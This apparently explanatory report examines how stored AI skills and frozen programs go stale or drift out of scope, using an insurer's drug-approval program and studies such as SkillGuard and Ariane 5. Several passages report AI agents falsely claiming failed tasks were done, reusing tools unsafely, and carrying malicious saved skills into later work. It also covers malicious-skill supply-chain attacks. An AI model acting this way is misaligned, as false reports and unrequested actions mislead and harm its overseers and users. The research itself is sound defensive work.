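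Lockfiles for skills began to appear in 2026. Astro's *lockfile* describes one that lists each skill's source, its branch or tag, the hash of the installed revision, and a mark of "pin" or "auto". One of its examples follows the main branch of Anthropic's skill collection with automatic updates. The hash on that line helps identify later which revision was installed, but it doesn't restrict later updates, so an approved skill has to be marked "pin". According to Gooding (2026), in *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management*, the package manager vlt added lockfile versioning in October for skills that come with JavaScript libraries.

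*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a more ambitious tool, SkillFortify. Its lockfile records the exact version and SHA-256 digest of every skill, along with the permissions the organisation allows. Before writing the file, the tool searches for a combination of versions that meets every skill's requirements and requires no forbidden permission. This search took about 27 milliseconds for 1,000 skills. At installation, the tool recomputes each digest and compares it with the one in the lockfile.

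SkillFortify also inspects the contents of skills. On a purpose-built set, it detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj points out that the harmless examples were unusually easy, since real skills often use the network and run commands for good reasons. The tool found only 4 of 8 skills whose names imitated a well-known skill, and none of the 8 that took the name of an organisation's internal package. Nothing inside such a skill reveals the deception. A user who installs by digest from an approved list would avoid both tricks, because a lookalike has a different digest.

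The least convincing part of SkillFortify is its trust score. Each skill gets four marks between 0 and 1, and by default the score is

T = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history.

The tool then multiplies this by the lowest score among the skill's dependencies. A result below 0.25 gives level 0 ("unsigned"). Level 1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, level 2 ("community verified") at 0.5, and level 3 ("formally verified") at 0.75.

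These names imply more than the sum can establish. An anonymous, unsigned skill that nobody has used counts as "community verified" if the analysis finds nothing and the skill has no recorded security problems, because it scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A signed, popular skill with a clean history scores 0.7 and gets the same level even if the analysis found a critical violation. SkillFortify also doesn't yet check signatures, and it lacks much of the outside data the score needs. An insurer would do better to require specific facts, such as a particular digest, a particular reviewer and no critical findings, than to let a high mark on one factor make up for a missing mark on another.

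The score also halves about every 69 days without an update, so a skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.14 after 180 days. An update triggers a fresh assessment and ends the decline. This makes some sense for public packages, because neglected ones often have unrepaired weaknesses. But when a frozen program is updated, the evidence from the old review stops applying, so the new version needs a new approval however well its maintainers look after it.

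### The cost of approving every update

Tying approval to exact versions creates work. Suppose the insurer's program has 60 libraries in its dependency closure, and each has a new version every two months. Reviewing these 360 updates a year at 15 minutes each would take 90 hours, nine times as long as the review of the program itself. If the insurer allowed only ten hours for all of them, reviewers would have 100 seconds for each.

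Reviewers with that workload would probably start approving updates by habit, just as Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Requiring approval for every update can therefore produce many approvals that provide little assurance.

Skipping updates can leave security holes unrepaired. But most updates don't need to be installed on the day they're released, and waiting can help. In the May 2026 attack, an organisation that installed strictly from an older lockfile would not have received the malicious versions.

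The easiest remedy is to use fewer dependencies. A program that applies three rules to four values shouldn't need 60 libraries, and the insurer can ask the model to write it using only Python's standard library. For any dependencies that remain, reviewers can check ordinary updates together once a quarter, looking only at what changed and rerunning the tests from the original review. Urgent security fixes can go through a faster check by one person on call.

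Some organisations will want software to approve routine updates. SLSA allows this even at its highest source level. An organisation may give a "trusted robot" a standing exception from two-person review, provided no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA's example is Dependabot, which updates dependencies. A conventional program with fixed rules can meet that condition, but this would be harder with an AI agent because its behaviour also depends on what it reads, including update notes written by the people whose work it is supposed to check.

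## How an unchanged artifact goes out of date

An artifact is *stale* if it has stayed the same but is no longer right because its surroundings have changed. The checks at launch can show that a server is running the program the reviewers approved in January, but not that January's coverage terms still apply.

Suppose the insurer lowers its BMI threshold from 30 to 27 on 1 July. The next day, it receives a request for a patient without diabetes who has a BMI of 28.5 and has already tried the required treatment. The patient now qualifies for the drug. The launcher confirms that the digest matches, the signature is valid and the libraries are the approved ones, and the model reads the chart correctly. The program then compares 28.5 with the old threshold of 30 and denies the request. In the code that Trooskens and colleagues print, the recorded reason would be "Does not meet criteria" and the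 logged rules version would be "v1.0". Both entries would look normal. The statement that the reviewer signed in January lists the libraries and the chart-reading model but not the coverage terms, so the launcher cannot check whether the terms have changed.

### Loud and silent failure

A stale program fails *loudly* if it stops or reports an error, and *silently* if it keeps running and gives wrong results. A clinic's new chart template, for example, could cause either failure. If the template leaves out the BMI and the model returns an empty value, the program stops because Python can't compare that value with 30. If the template adds a target BMI next to the current one and the model picks the target, the program uses the wrong number and reports no error.

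A loud failure delays some patients, but the insurer soon hears about it. A silent failure can last until somebody happens to compare the decisions with the current terms. If 4% of requests come from patients whom the new threshold should help, the unchanged program wrongly denies about 20 of the 500 requests between July and December. In the earlier worked example, unreviewed regeneration produced that many errors over 1,000 runs.

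Whether a change produces an error often depends on other people's software. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites SilentProbe, a study of commercial web services. Requests that broke rules found only in the prose of the documentation failed silently for 44 of 61 rules, compared with none of the 111 rules that software could check automatically. Four of five services tested also ignored a field they didn't recognise. Xu and colleagues built a calendar service that behaves this way. After it renames the field "attendees" to "guests", it still accepts requests with the old name, stores a meeting without participants and reports success. A frozen program that uses the old name would keep creating such meetings indefinitely.

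Prose instructions can still work after a redesign that breaks a script, as with the general descriptions in AgentRR. But a model that reads "approve at a BMI of 30 or more" in a stored skill has no indication that the number is out of date.

### Scientific workflows and hospital alerts

Scientists ran into this problem before language models existed. Taverna let them link web services into a *workflow*, which might fetch a gene sequence from one database and search another for similar ones. Many shared their workflows online so that others could repeat the analysis. *Why workflows break* (Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues, 2012) tested a set of these and found that as many as 80% no longer ran or gave the same results. The main cause was that outside services had changed or disappeared. Some workflows also lacked example data or the software environment they needed.

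That 80% combines obvious failures with silent ones, and a public collection probably includes many workflows that their authors had abandoned. An insurer's program that depends on little outside software should last longer. But the risk grows with the number of outside services a program uses. If ten services each have an independent 5% chance of a breaking change within a year, the chance of at least one such change is about 40%.

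Alerts in hospital record systems are a closer parallel to the insurer's rules. They interrupt a doctor when a fixed condition is met, such as a risky combination of drugs. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and institutional policy as contributors to malfunctions. A software release may stop an alert from appearing. If recommendations change, the alert still appears when its condition is met but gives outdated advice.

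### Skills that fall behind a software release

Many skills tell an agent how to use a particular piece of software, so a new release can make them stale. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, studied this with 57 public software projects, mostly tools for building AI systems. They chose 105 transitions from an older release to a newer one and prepared each in three steps:

1. Two models each wrote a set of skills for the older release, without seeing the newer one.
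2. An expert picked the better set, corrected it and checked it against the older code. The researchers then froze it.
3. A script compared the frozen skills with the official record of code changes and flagged lines that might be out of date. People then went through the skills, added stale lines that the script had missed and confirmed every line against the record.

The median set had 92 stale lines, with a range of 5 to 375. One set covered Flask, a tool for building websites. Its skills included instructions for switching between development and production with FLASK_ENV, a setting that the newer release had removed. A script that reads the removed property would stop with an error, but one that only sets FLASK_ENV would run normally, even though the setting no longer has any effect.

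Duan and colleagues then asked six AI agents to update the frozen skills. Each agent received the skills and the full record of changes, so it didn't have to discover that anything had changed. If *G* is the set of stale lines and *R* is the set of old lines that the agent deleted or rewrote, the scores are

recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|

precision = |G ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|).

Recall is the share of stale lines that the agent changed, and precision is the share of the lines it changed that were stale. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Suppose a set has 100 stale lines and an agent changes 80 lines, of which 60 were stale. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 75% and its F1 is about 67%.

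Average F1 ranged from 29.9% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Today's best models are newer and probably score higher.

The agents made two kinds of error. Some left stale text in place, often because they never opened the file that contained it. MiniMax-M2.5 looked at only about half of the affected files and dealt with 22.6% of the stale lines. Others changed too much. GPT-5.4 dealt with 74.6% of the stale lines, but it altered nearly three times as many lines as were stale, and its precision was 55.7%. Some of those extra edits may have been harmless, because the score doesn't measure the quality of the new wording, but they all replaced expert-checked text with unreviewed text.

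On the 20 hardest transitions, telling the agents which files were affected raised the average F1 from 32.8% to only 45.0%. They still had to work out which sentences in those files the release had made false.

An insurer can't use the study to estimate how often a release makes a skill stale, because the researchers favoured releases with visible changes to how people use the software and excluded any transition that left no line stale. Evidence on other kinds of stored procedure is no better. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, found no robot study that changed conditions in a controlled way and reported what share of a stored code library still worked.

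### Environment contracts

An organisation with hundreds of skills can't reread them all whenever a package changes, so it needs a warning that names the affected skills. The simplest monitor collects every web address and version number in a skill and raises an alarm when one of them changes. Many of those alarms are useless. A new release of a library may matter if the skill installs version 2.1, but not if a comment merely mentions that somebody once tested the skill with that version.

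Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor called SkillGuard around this difference. It looks for *environment contracts*, which are testable assumptions about the outside world that must hold for an artifact to work as intended. The software stores each candidate as a record

c = (t, r, v, e),

where *t* is the type of assumption, *r* is its role, *v* is the value to check and *e* is the passage that contains it. The role is *operational* if the skill relies on the value to run or to give correct results, and *incidental* if it doesn't. A change in the outside world has the form

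d = (t′, o, n, s),

with a type, an old value, a new value and a source. SkillGuard reports a violation only if the role is operational, the two types are compatible and *v* matches the old value *o*.

For the insurer's program, one contract would contain the type "configuration", the role "operational", the value "BMI threshold 30" and the line of code that applies the threshold. The July change, which comes from the new coverage terms, lowers the threshold from 30 to 27 and so violates the contract. If a comment in the code says that doctors define obesity as a BMI of 30 or more, that 30 is incidental, so the new threshold doesn't affect it.

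SkillGuard works in three stages:

1. Extraction: fixed text patterns find explicit mentions, such as web addresses, version numbers and names of settings. A language model adds assumptions that appear only in prose, such as the expected format of a response, and assigns the roles. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.
2. Validation: if somebody supplies a list of known changes, the software compares the operational records with it. Otherwise it consults live sources, such as package registries and the web addresses themselves.
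3. Repair: a model receives the skill, the violated contract and the passage concerned, with the old and new values if they are known. It writes two corrected versions, and the software accepts the first one that contains the new value and no longer contains the old one.

These checks test the outside world and can run before anyone uses the skill, whereas the check functions in AgentRR test an agent's actions during replay.

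Fan and colleagues also built DriftBench, a test set of 880 cases. In 281 of them a change makes the skill stale, and the other 599 are controls in which the skill is still valid. Probes that checked raw values without contracts had a false-positive rate of 40%, while SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls. Most of the controls were easy, because 349 involved no change in the outside world, only an identical or reformatted skill. The other 250 are better evidence, because in those a value had changed but the skill didn't depend on it.

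However, it missed many real problems. Given a list of known changes, it caught 76% of the stale cases with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. One reason is that the model sometimes mislabels operational values as incidental. Fan and colleagues compared the model's labels with people's on 200 mentions and found that it recognised 83% of the operational ones.

A trial on 49 real skills, without a list of changes, was closer to normal use. Before running SkillGuard, the researchers determined that 22 of the skills were stale and 27 were not. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86%. Reviewers later decided that the other two were also stale, but Fan and colleagues kept the 86% figure. This was sensible, since one of the two was a redirected documentation page, which they describe in their introduction as possibly harmless.

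An organisation should be more careful with the skills that SkillGuard did not flag. Of those 35 skills, 10 (29%) were stale, compared with 45% of all 49 skills. A clean result therefore reduced the risk of staleness by about a third, which is far too little to justify renewing an approval.

The model repaired skills far more often when it was told what had changed. When told only that "the skill is stale", it fixed 2 of 20 skills (10%). With the violated contract, it fixed 25 of 32 (78%), and with a plain description of the change, it fixed 12 of 20 (60%). The gap between 60% and 78% could be due to chance in samples this small, so much of the benefit may come from knowing what changed, whether from the contract or a description. A skill counted as fixed if the new value had replaced the old one, so a "repaired" skill may still be wrong. It is also a new version that nobody has approved.

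### What these checks cannot see

SkillGuard's live checks depend on public sources such as package registries, which don't list an insurer's BMI threshold, so the insurer has to supply that information itself. It could keep its coverage terms in a single versioned document and add the document's digest to the reviewer's signed statement. When the terms change, the digests no longer match and the launcher refuses to start the program, which would otherwise keep running on outdated terms without anyone noticing. This check would also stop the program when somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the terms, so a busy insurer might prefer to record the individual values, such as the threshold of 30, as contracts.

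A field's meaning can change while its possible values stay the same. Suppose the insurer changes which drug patients must try first. The program still has the model check whether step therapy has failed, and the model still returns yes or no, but the fixed prompt may describe the old drug. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in the documentation of the task manager Todoist and in two connectors that let AI agents use it, where priority 1 is the highest in some places and the lowest in others. A monitor that compares values can't detect a reversal of such a scale, because 1 is valid before and after.

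Some assumptions appear in neither the specification nor the code. The insurer's rules, for example, rely on the BMI on the chart being recent. If clinics start copying old measurements into new charts, no extracted contract covers the change. The chart-reading model's behaviour is also hard to monitor with these contracts. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that the values it extracts may drift while their format stays valid, and they did not measure this drift over a long period.

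Running the program detects more stale cases than inspecting its text. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, a simulated trial run in a complete copy of the environment detected every stale case, but few organisations have such a copy for every skill.

Tests can go out of date too. If the insurer reruns January's test cases in July, the program passes, because the expected answers also assume a threshold of 30. The people who set the coverage terms therefore need to maintain the expected answers separately from the program. Then the program will fail the test case for a patient with a BMI of 28.5 on the day the terms change.

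### Whether a new program would be more current

A program can be out of date even when a language model regenerates it on the day the insurer needs it, because the model's training data end at a certain date, its *knowledge cut-off*. A program that the model writes from memory in July may contain last year's threshold or call a function that a library has since removed.

In a small test in Duan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 carried out one task for each of ten software projects, and people scored the results out of 10. It did much worse from memory alone, averaging 5.88, than when it could read the project's source code (8.64) or use stored skills instead of the source (8.68). Reading the source each time took about 273,000 tokens per task, compared with 52,000 for the skills. But a model that reads the current source can pick up the next release's changes, while the stored skills stay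 as they were.

Xu and colleagues tested more directly when an agent making a fresh attempt detects a change. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail, and had agents based on six models perform tasks with them. Some agents were new to the service. Others had just completed a similar task on the other version, and nobody told them about the switch.

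| Current documentation | Agents new to the service | Agents that had used the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the full rule | 88% to 100% succeeded | 26% to 49% succeeded |
| Gives the allowed values but not their meaning | 63% succeeded | 23% succeeded |

With full documentation, new agents looked up what they needed and nearly always succeeded. The experienced agents mostly copied their earlier request without checking, even when the tool's current definition showed the new field name. In 347 of their 348 failed runs, they reported that the task was done.

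The objection about cut-off dates is stronger when documentation is incomplete. In that case, the new agents relied on what they had learned in training. They were always right when the service numbered January as month 1, but right 40% of the time when it numbered January as month 0.

A new program therefore reflects a change if the current rule is written down, the model reads it, and no older version is available to copy. The insurer might easily miss these conditions. If every request for a new program includes January's specification, all the programs written in July will use a threshold of 30. If the agent keeps notes from earlier runs, it may copy the old rule from them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, stored notes and skills from the old version cut success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with notes from the current version.

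Telling the experienced agents that the service had been updated, and putting version numbers on its tools, raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the agents' general instructions. An insurer that regenerates the artifact should therefore put the current terms in the request.

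If somebody keeps those terms up to date, regeneration has an advantage, because the next program can follow the new threshold without anyone having to remember that an old program exists. But regenerating means the insurer gives up the review, so a misreading of the new clause would take effect as quickly as a correct reading.

Some of the protection that Xu and colleagues tested also works in frozen code. They told agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch. This raised success to 91% with full documentation and 69% without, but more than doubled the number of model calls. A frozen program can make the same comparison with one extra request to the service and no model, and stop if the stored record differs from the expected one. This check would catch the meeting without participants on the first run. It would not catch the old BMI threshold, because the service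 would correctly store the denial that the program issued.

Having a model rewrite stored skills at regular intervals is a poor substitute for finding out what has changed. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had models revise skills repeatedly without feedback on the results. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 39.9% of a fixed set of tasks with the original skills and 26.7% after 30 rounds of revision. More than half of the drop came in the first round. If the insurer wants a model to update its program in July, it should give the model the new coverage terms and test the result on patients with a BMI between 27 and 30.

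## Reuse for a purpose the reviewer did not consider

An insurer can keep its program, libraries and coverage terms unchanged since January and still get wrong decisions if it uses the program for cases the reviewers did not consider. Suppose the reviewers approved the prior-authorisation program for adults, and in April the insurer takes over a health plan that also covers children. The children's requests arrive in the same format, so the program processes them like any others.

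A BMI of 30 is a threshold for adults. For children, doctors compare BMI with a reference group of the same age and sex. A 12-year-old with a BMI of 27 has obesity, but the program denies the request because 27 is less than 30. The program can also wrongly approve a child below the drug's minimum age, because its first rule approves anyone with a type 2 diabetes diagnosis. The model extracts four fields from the chart, and age isn't one of them, so nothing in the rules or the decision log would show that the patient was a child.

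### Approval scope and context drift

The *approval scope* of the insurer's program has five parts:

- version: the program with the digest that the reviewer signed;
- inputs: the charts of adult patients;
- environment: the listed libraries, the named chart-reading model and January's coverage terms;
- permissions: reading charts and writing to the decision log;
- purpose: deciding first requests for GLP-1 drugs.

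*Context drift* is the gradual extension of an artifact to inputs or purposes outside its approved scope. Each step can look too small to need a new approval. The insurer might add a second GLP-1 drug, then one that also acts on another hormone, then patients aged 17.

A program's purpose can change even when every input looks normal. Suppose a patient starts the drug at a BMI of 33, loses weight and asks for a renewal at 28. If the insurer uses the same program for renewals, the program will deny the request because the drug has lowered the patient's BMI below the threshold.

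The insurer can tell drift from staleness by asking whether the program would have been right about the same case in January and whether the approval covered cases like it.

| Wrong decision | Right in January? | Within the approval scope? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves an adult whose BMI of 27.4 the model misread as 274 | No | Yes | A fault the reviewers missed |
| Denies an adult with a BMI of 28.5 after the threshold falls to 27 | Yes | Yes, in January | Staleness |
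| Denies a 12-year-old with a BMI of 27 | No | No | Context drift |

A stale program needs an update, but one whose use has drifted may need no change, only an end to the new use. A monitor like SkillGuard checks for changes in the outside world, so it would not flag the children's requests.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) reports that the rocket carried practically the same inertial reference system as the older Ariane 4. This system measures orientation and movement, and part of its software aligns it before launch. On Ariane 4, the alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown halted at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it. The board presumed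 that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The failure then unfolded in four steps:

1. The alignment software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
2. The value was too large, and the code had no protection against the resulting error.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
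4. The main computer treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three, the horizontal velocity value, stayed within the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

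Ariane 4's successful flights were therefore no evidence that the conversion would work on Ariane 5. They had tested it only with values that Ariane 4's trajectory could produce, so more such flights would not have shown whether it could handle larger ones. Similarly, a thousand correct decisions about adults don't show that the insurer's program is right about children.

No one tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory either. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the unit's specification listed no limits on its use. The simulations of complete flights used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered the unit already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. The source code didn't directly explain why three variables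 were unprotected, and the volume of other documents effectively hid the reason from outside reviewers.

Drift was only part of the problem. The board blamed errors in specification and design. Even for Ariane 4, nobody had fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off, though this weakness was harmless on that rocket.

### Tools that agents carry into new tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether AI agents make a similar mistake with tools they have written. They prepared 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security weakness. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. The second was similar, but using the tool carelessly could do damage.

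Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In 34.5% of all cases the stored tool was faulty from the start. In the other 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent applied it unsafely, usually by omitting a security check. Even a perfect review of each tool when the agent stored it could therefore have prevented only about half of the unsafe outcomes.

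The boundary between these groups depends partly on what a tool is for. One agent wrote a tool that unpacks archive files without checking the file paths inside them. That is reasonable for archives the user made, but in the second task the archive contained a path that could cause the tool to overwrite a system file. Shao and colleagues present the tool as insecure. If its description had limited it to trusted archives, the same code would have been a sound tool used outside its purpose.

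The 65.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents because the models date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight models tested, also judged the outcomes for all eight, and its own unsafe rate was the lowest, at 56%. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for the second task, so we can't tell how much of the danger came from reuse.

Shao and colleagues built five more realistic cases by hand, beyond the 25. In one, a user asked an agent based on GPT-4.1 to remove personal details from a customer database. The agent wrote a filter that looked for columns such as "name" and "phone". The user then asked it to do the same for medical records before passing them to a commercial team. The agent reused the filter, which left in each patient's age, postal code and hospital department. Together, such details can identify someone even without their name.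 A reviewer who had seen the filter used only on customer data might well have approved it. However, the second request pushed the agent towards this mistake by mentioning a tight deadline and asking it to use existing capabilities.

In another case, an agent had written a tool that makes two folders identical. When the user later asked the agent to update one database settings file on a live system, it chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. The tool worked as intended, but it had far more power than the new task required.

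### When software decides that a plan applies

In these cases an agent chose the tool, whereas a plan cache automatically reuses a stored plan when a new request looks similar to an old one. If a person approved the plan for the old request, the cache in effect extends that approval to the new one.

Similar wording is weak evidence that two requests need the same plan. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) reports that "check email" and "send email" have a similarity score of 0.91 although they require different actions, while two phrasings of the same request can score only 0.65. Basu also tested similarity matching on 1,193 requests to assistants and smart devices. With a threshold of 0.70, the software found a match for 16.9% of the requests, and 83.1% of those matches were right. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the share of matched requests by about two-thirds,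 to 5.6%, but raised the share of correct matches only to 84.8%.

Nearly all the requests used to test AgentReuse, the system for phone assistants, could use an earlier plan. This helps explain why the system seems much more accurate, with 99.3% of its matches correct. Li and colleagues' figures imply that only about 54 of the 2,644 requests needed a new plan, and that the system wrongly matched about 17 of those, or 31%.

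This matters more in ordinary use, where Li and colleagues estimate that only about 30% of requests resemble an earlier one. If the same error rates held for 1,000 ordinary requests, the system would correctly match about 285 of the 300 reusable ones and wrongly match about 220 of the other 700, so about 44% of the reused plans would be wrong. This is a rough estimate from 54 requests, and ordinary requests may be easier to tell apart. Still, the 99.3% figure is little evidence of how well the system recognises a request outside a plan's scope.

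Drift can also make matching rules unreliable. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, studied caches that return stored answers. In one test, they used the first 10% of a stream of requests to set a similarity threshold that kept wrong answers below 1% of requests, then froze it. The requests were sorted by category, so later ones differed from those used to set the threshold. By the end, wrong answers had reached 11.4 to 12.5 times the limit.

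### Keeping a program within its scope

The insurer can start by making the program require the facts that define its scope. *Typed inputs* are fields with a fixed meaning and format, such as a date of birth, a drug chosen from a list, or a choice between "first request" and "renewal". *Preconditions* are tests that a request must pass before the program applies any coverage rule. Here they would require a patient aged 18 or over, an approved drug and a first request. A request that leaves any of these fields empty should fail.

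Typed inputs prevent false matches only if their values are correct. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a cache for database questions that compares fields instead of wording. The cache made no false matches in 1,395 controlled queries. But when a model turned 63 deliberately ambiguous questions into fields, it got only 44.4% right, and many of the wrong versions had a valid format. Stricter checks reduced wrong versions from 30 to 9 but rejected 54% of the questions. The insurer should therefore take the date of birth from its membership records rather than have a model infer it from the chart.

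Preconditions also cover only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. After the Ariane 5 failure, the board recommended identifying the implicit assumptions in all flight software, checking them against the limits on the equipment's use, and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. For the insurer, this means asking which patients each rule would be wrong for and including some of them in the tests.

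When a request fails a precondition, the program should pass it to a person instead of deciding it. This is safe only if something else can take over. Ariane's inertial units were designed to shut down when they couldn't handle a value, which made sense if the cause was a random hardware fault and the backup still worked. But both units ran the same software, so both shut down and the rocket lost guidance. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data instead. If an insurer's program doesn't decide children's requests, the insurer needs staff who can, or the children will be left waiting.

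A new use should also get a fresh check before it begins. Shao and colleagues propose having a model recheck a tool's safety whenever an agent reuses it in a new context, but they didn't test this. Models may do this poorly, just as Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code often misjudged what users had authorised. A person can shorten the check by comparing the new use with the five parts of the old scope and reviewing only what differs. Covering another brand of the same drug may require only a review of the coverage terms and a few tests, while covering children requires different rules, and therefore a new program with its own review.

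Random audits can reveal drift that nobody foresaw. Cui and colleagues' own cache sends a random share φ of the requests it could answer from storage to the model anyway, and compares the answers. If *A* audited requests turn out to have a wrong stored answer, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is

A × (1 − φ) / φ.

If the insurer had a person independently decide a random 5% of requests, each error found would suggest about 19 more among the requests not checked. This estimate is right on average, whatever order the requests arrive in. The audit could still miss rare kinds of request. With 20 children's requests in a year, there is a 36% chance that it would include none of them.

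### What a narrow scope costs

For some kinds of work, these limits remove most of the benefit of reuse. With a 1% limit on wrong answers, Cui and colleagues' cache could answer only 6.9% of a stream of web searches from storage. A cache with a fixed similarity threshold answered 23.2% but exceeded the error limit.

Other limits have smaller drawbacks. In the finance test of Agentic Plan Caching, matching on exact keywords kept most of the reuse that loose matching allowed and gave more accurate answers. Zhang and colleagues found that planning every answer from scratch was more accurate still, at 91%, but cost about twice as much. Better matching can also recover some of the lost reuse. On three streams of requests in random order, Cui and colleagues' cache reused 40% more answers than an earlier system with the same error limits. On Ariane 5, switching off the alignment software at lift-off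 would have sacrificed nothing, because it served no purpose in flight.

The staff time the insurer needs depends on how many requests fall outside the scope. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests do, and a person needs 15 minutes for each. That takes 25 hours, more than the ten hours spent reviewing the program, so the objection has some merit. But if 60 of the 100 are renewals, they take 15 hours, and the insurer could save time with a separate renewal program that takes ten hours to write and review. If only five of the 100 are for children, a person can decide them all in 75 minutes.

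## Artifacts that are reused without review

Some procedures have no approval scope because nobody approved them. Suppose an employee at the insurer asks an agent to summarise a patient's appeal, and the agent saves its steps as a skill called "appeal summary". Over the next months, the agent loads the skill for every appeal, although nobody has read the skill. This is *unreviewed reuse*, the repeated use of an artifact that nobody has approved for reuse. The employee may have checked the first summary, but that check did not cover the procedure.

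An unreviewed procedure can reach the insurer in three ways:

- An agent saves its own procedure after finishing a task.
- An employee installs a skill that somebody else published.
- An approved artifact brings in an unapproved part, such as a library that it downloads on each run or another skill that it tells the agent to use.

When an agent saves a skill, staff may not know it exists. An employee who installs a published skill could at least read it first, though a signature would show only who published it. An unapproved part is easy to overlook because the artifact that loads it has been approved.

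### How an agent carries harm into later work

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save their own procedures as skills. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends a project's local settings to a team server, and to save this as the standard set-up. Much later, somebody asks for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings again, although this time nobody asked it to. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

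Mao and colleagues call this *skill misevolution*. Harm has to pass three gates:

1. Writing: the agent puts an unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. Retrieval: a later task loads that skill.
3. Execution: the agent follows the skill and causes harm.

Their software starts each task in a fresh environment with a new conversation and keeps only the skill library, so that they can observe each gate separately. Any later change in behaviour must therefore come through the saved skills.

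The test has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, the agent works through three malicious tasks, then three harmless ones on a related subject, and goes through this cycle three times. It updates its library after every three tasks. The episode ends with three more harmless tasks in a new session, where the agent has only the final library. For comparison, Mao and colleagues ran the same tasks with agents that saved nothing.

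The tests covered Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Each agent ran with five methods for writing and updating skills, and Hermes also ran with its own built-in method, for 21 combinations in total. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there. A second AI judge found harm in 14 combinations instead of 15.

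On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new session's tasks. Every agent caused harm in 25% to 31% of tasks with one method, EvoSkill, but none did with another, SkillOpt. On OpenClaw, SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills, but the agent never loaded them.

In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the saved skill library also helped the agent complete more of the new session's tasks than it did without saved skills. A manager who judged the library by finished work would therefore keep it, and a reviewer might too. An AI judge rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average across the combinations was about 3.9.

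In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined further, three malicious tasks caused most of the increase in harm that nine did. Harm occurred in 16.0% of new-session tasks after no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates made little difference.

The experiment shows that saved skills can carry harm into later tasks, but it can't show how often this happens in practice. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a stronger model might refuse more of the malicious tasks. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and Mao and colleagues used an automated search to find kinds of task where the harm would carry over. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

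They conclude in their abstract that "the risk comes from skill evolution itself", but this control suggests that bad experience is usually needed too. Agents can get some of that experience in ordinary work. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, agents stored faulty tools after harmless requests.

### Checks at writing and at retrieval

Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, that works with any method of saving skills. When an agent writes a skill, the safeguard takes three steps:

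1. A component called the critic examines the skill and its history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks the unsafe passages.
2. Another component deletes or narrows those passages. It can't add any text.
3. The repaired version replaces the original if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, the original goes into the library with the critic's findings attached.

When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk. If a task ends in harm, it adds one to the harm count of every skill that the task loaded. It retires a skill whose harm count or risk score reaches a threshold.

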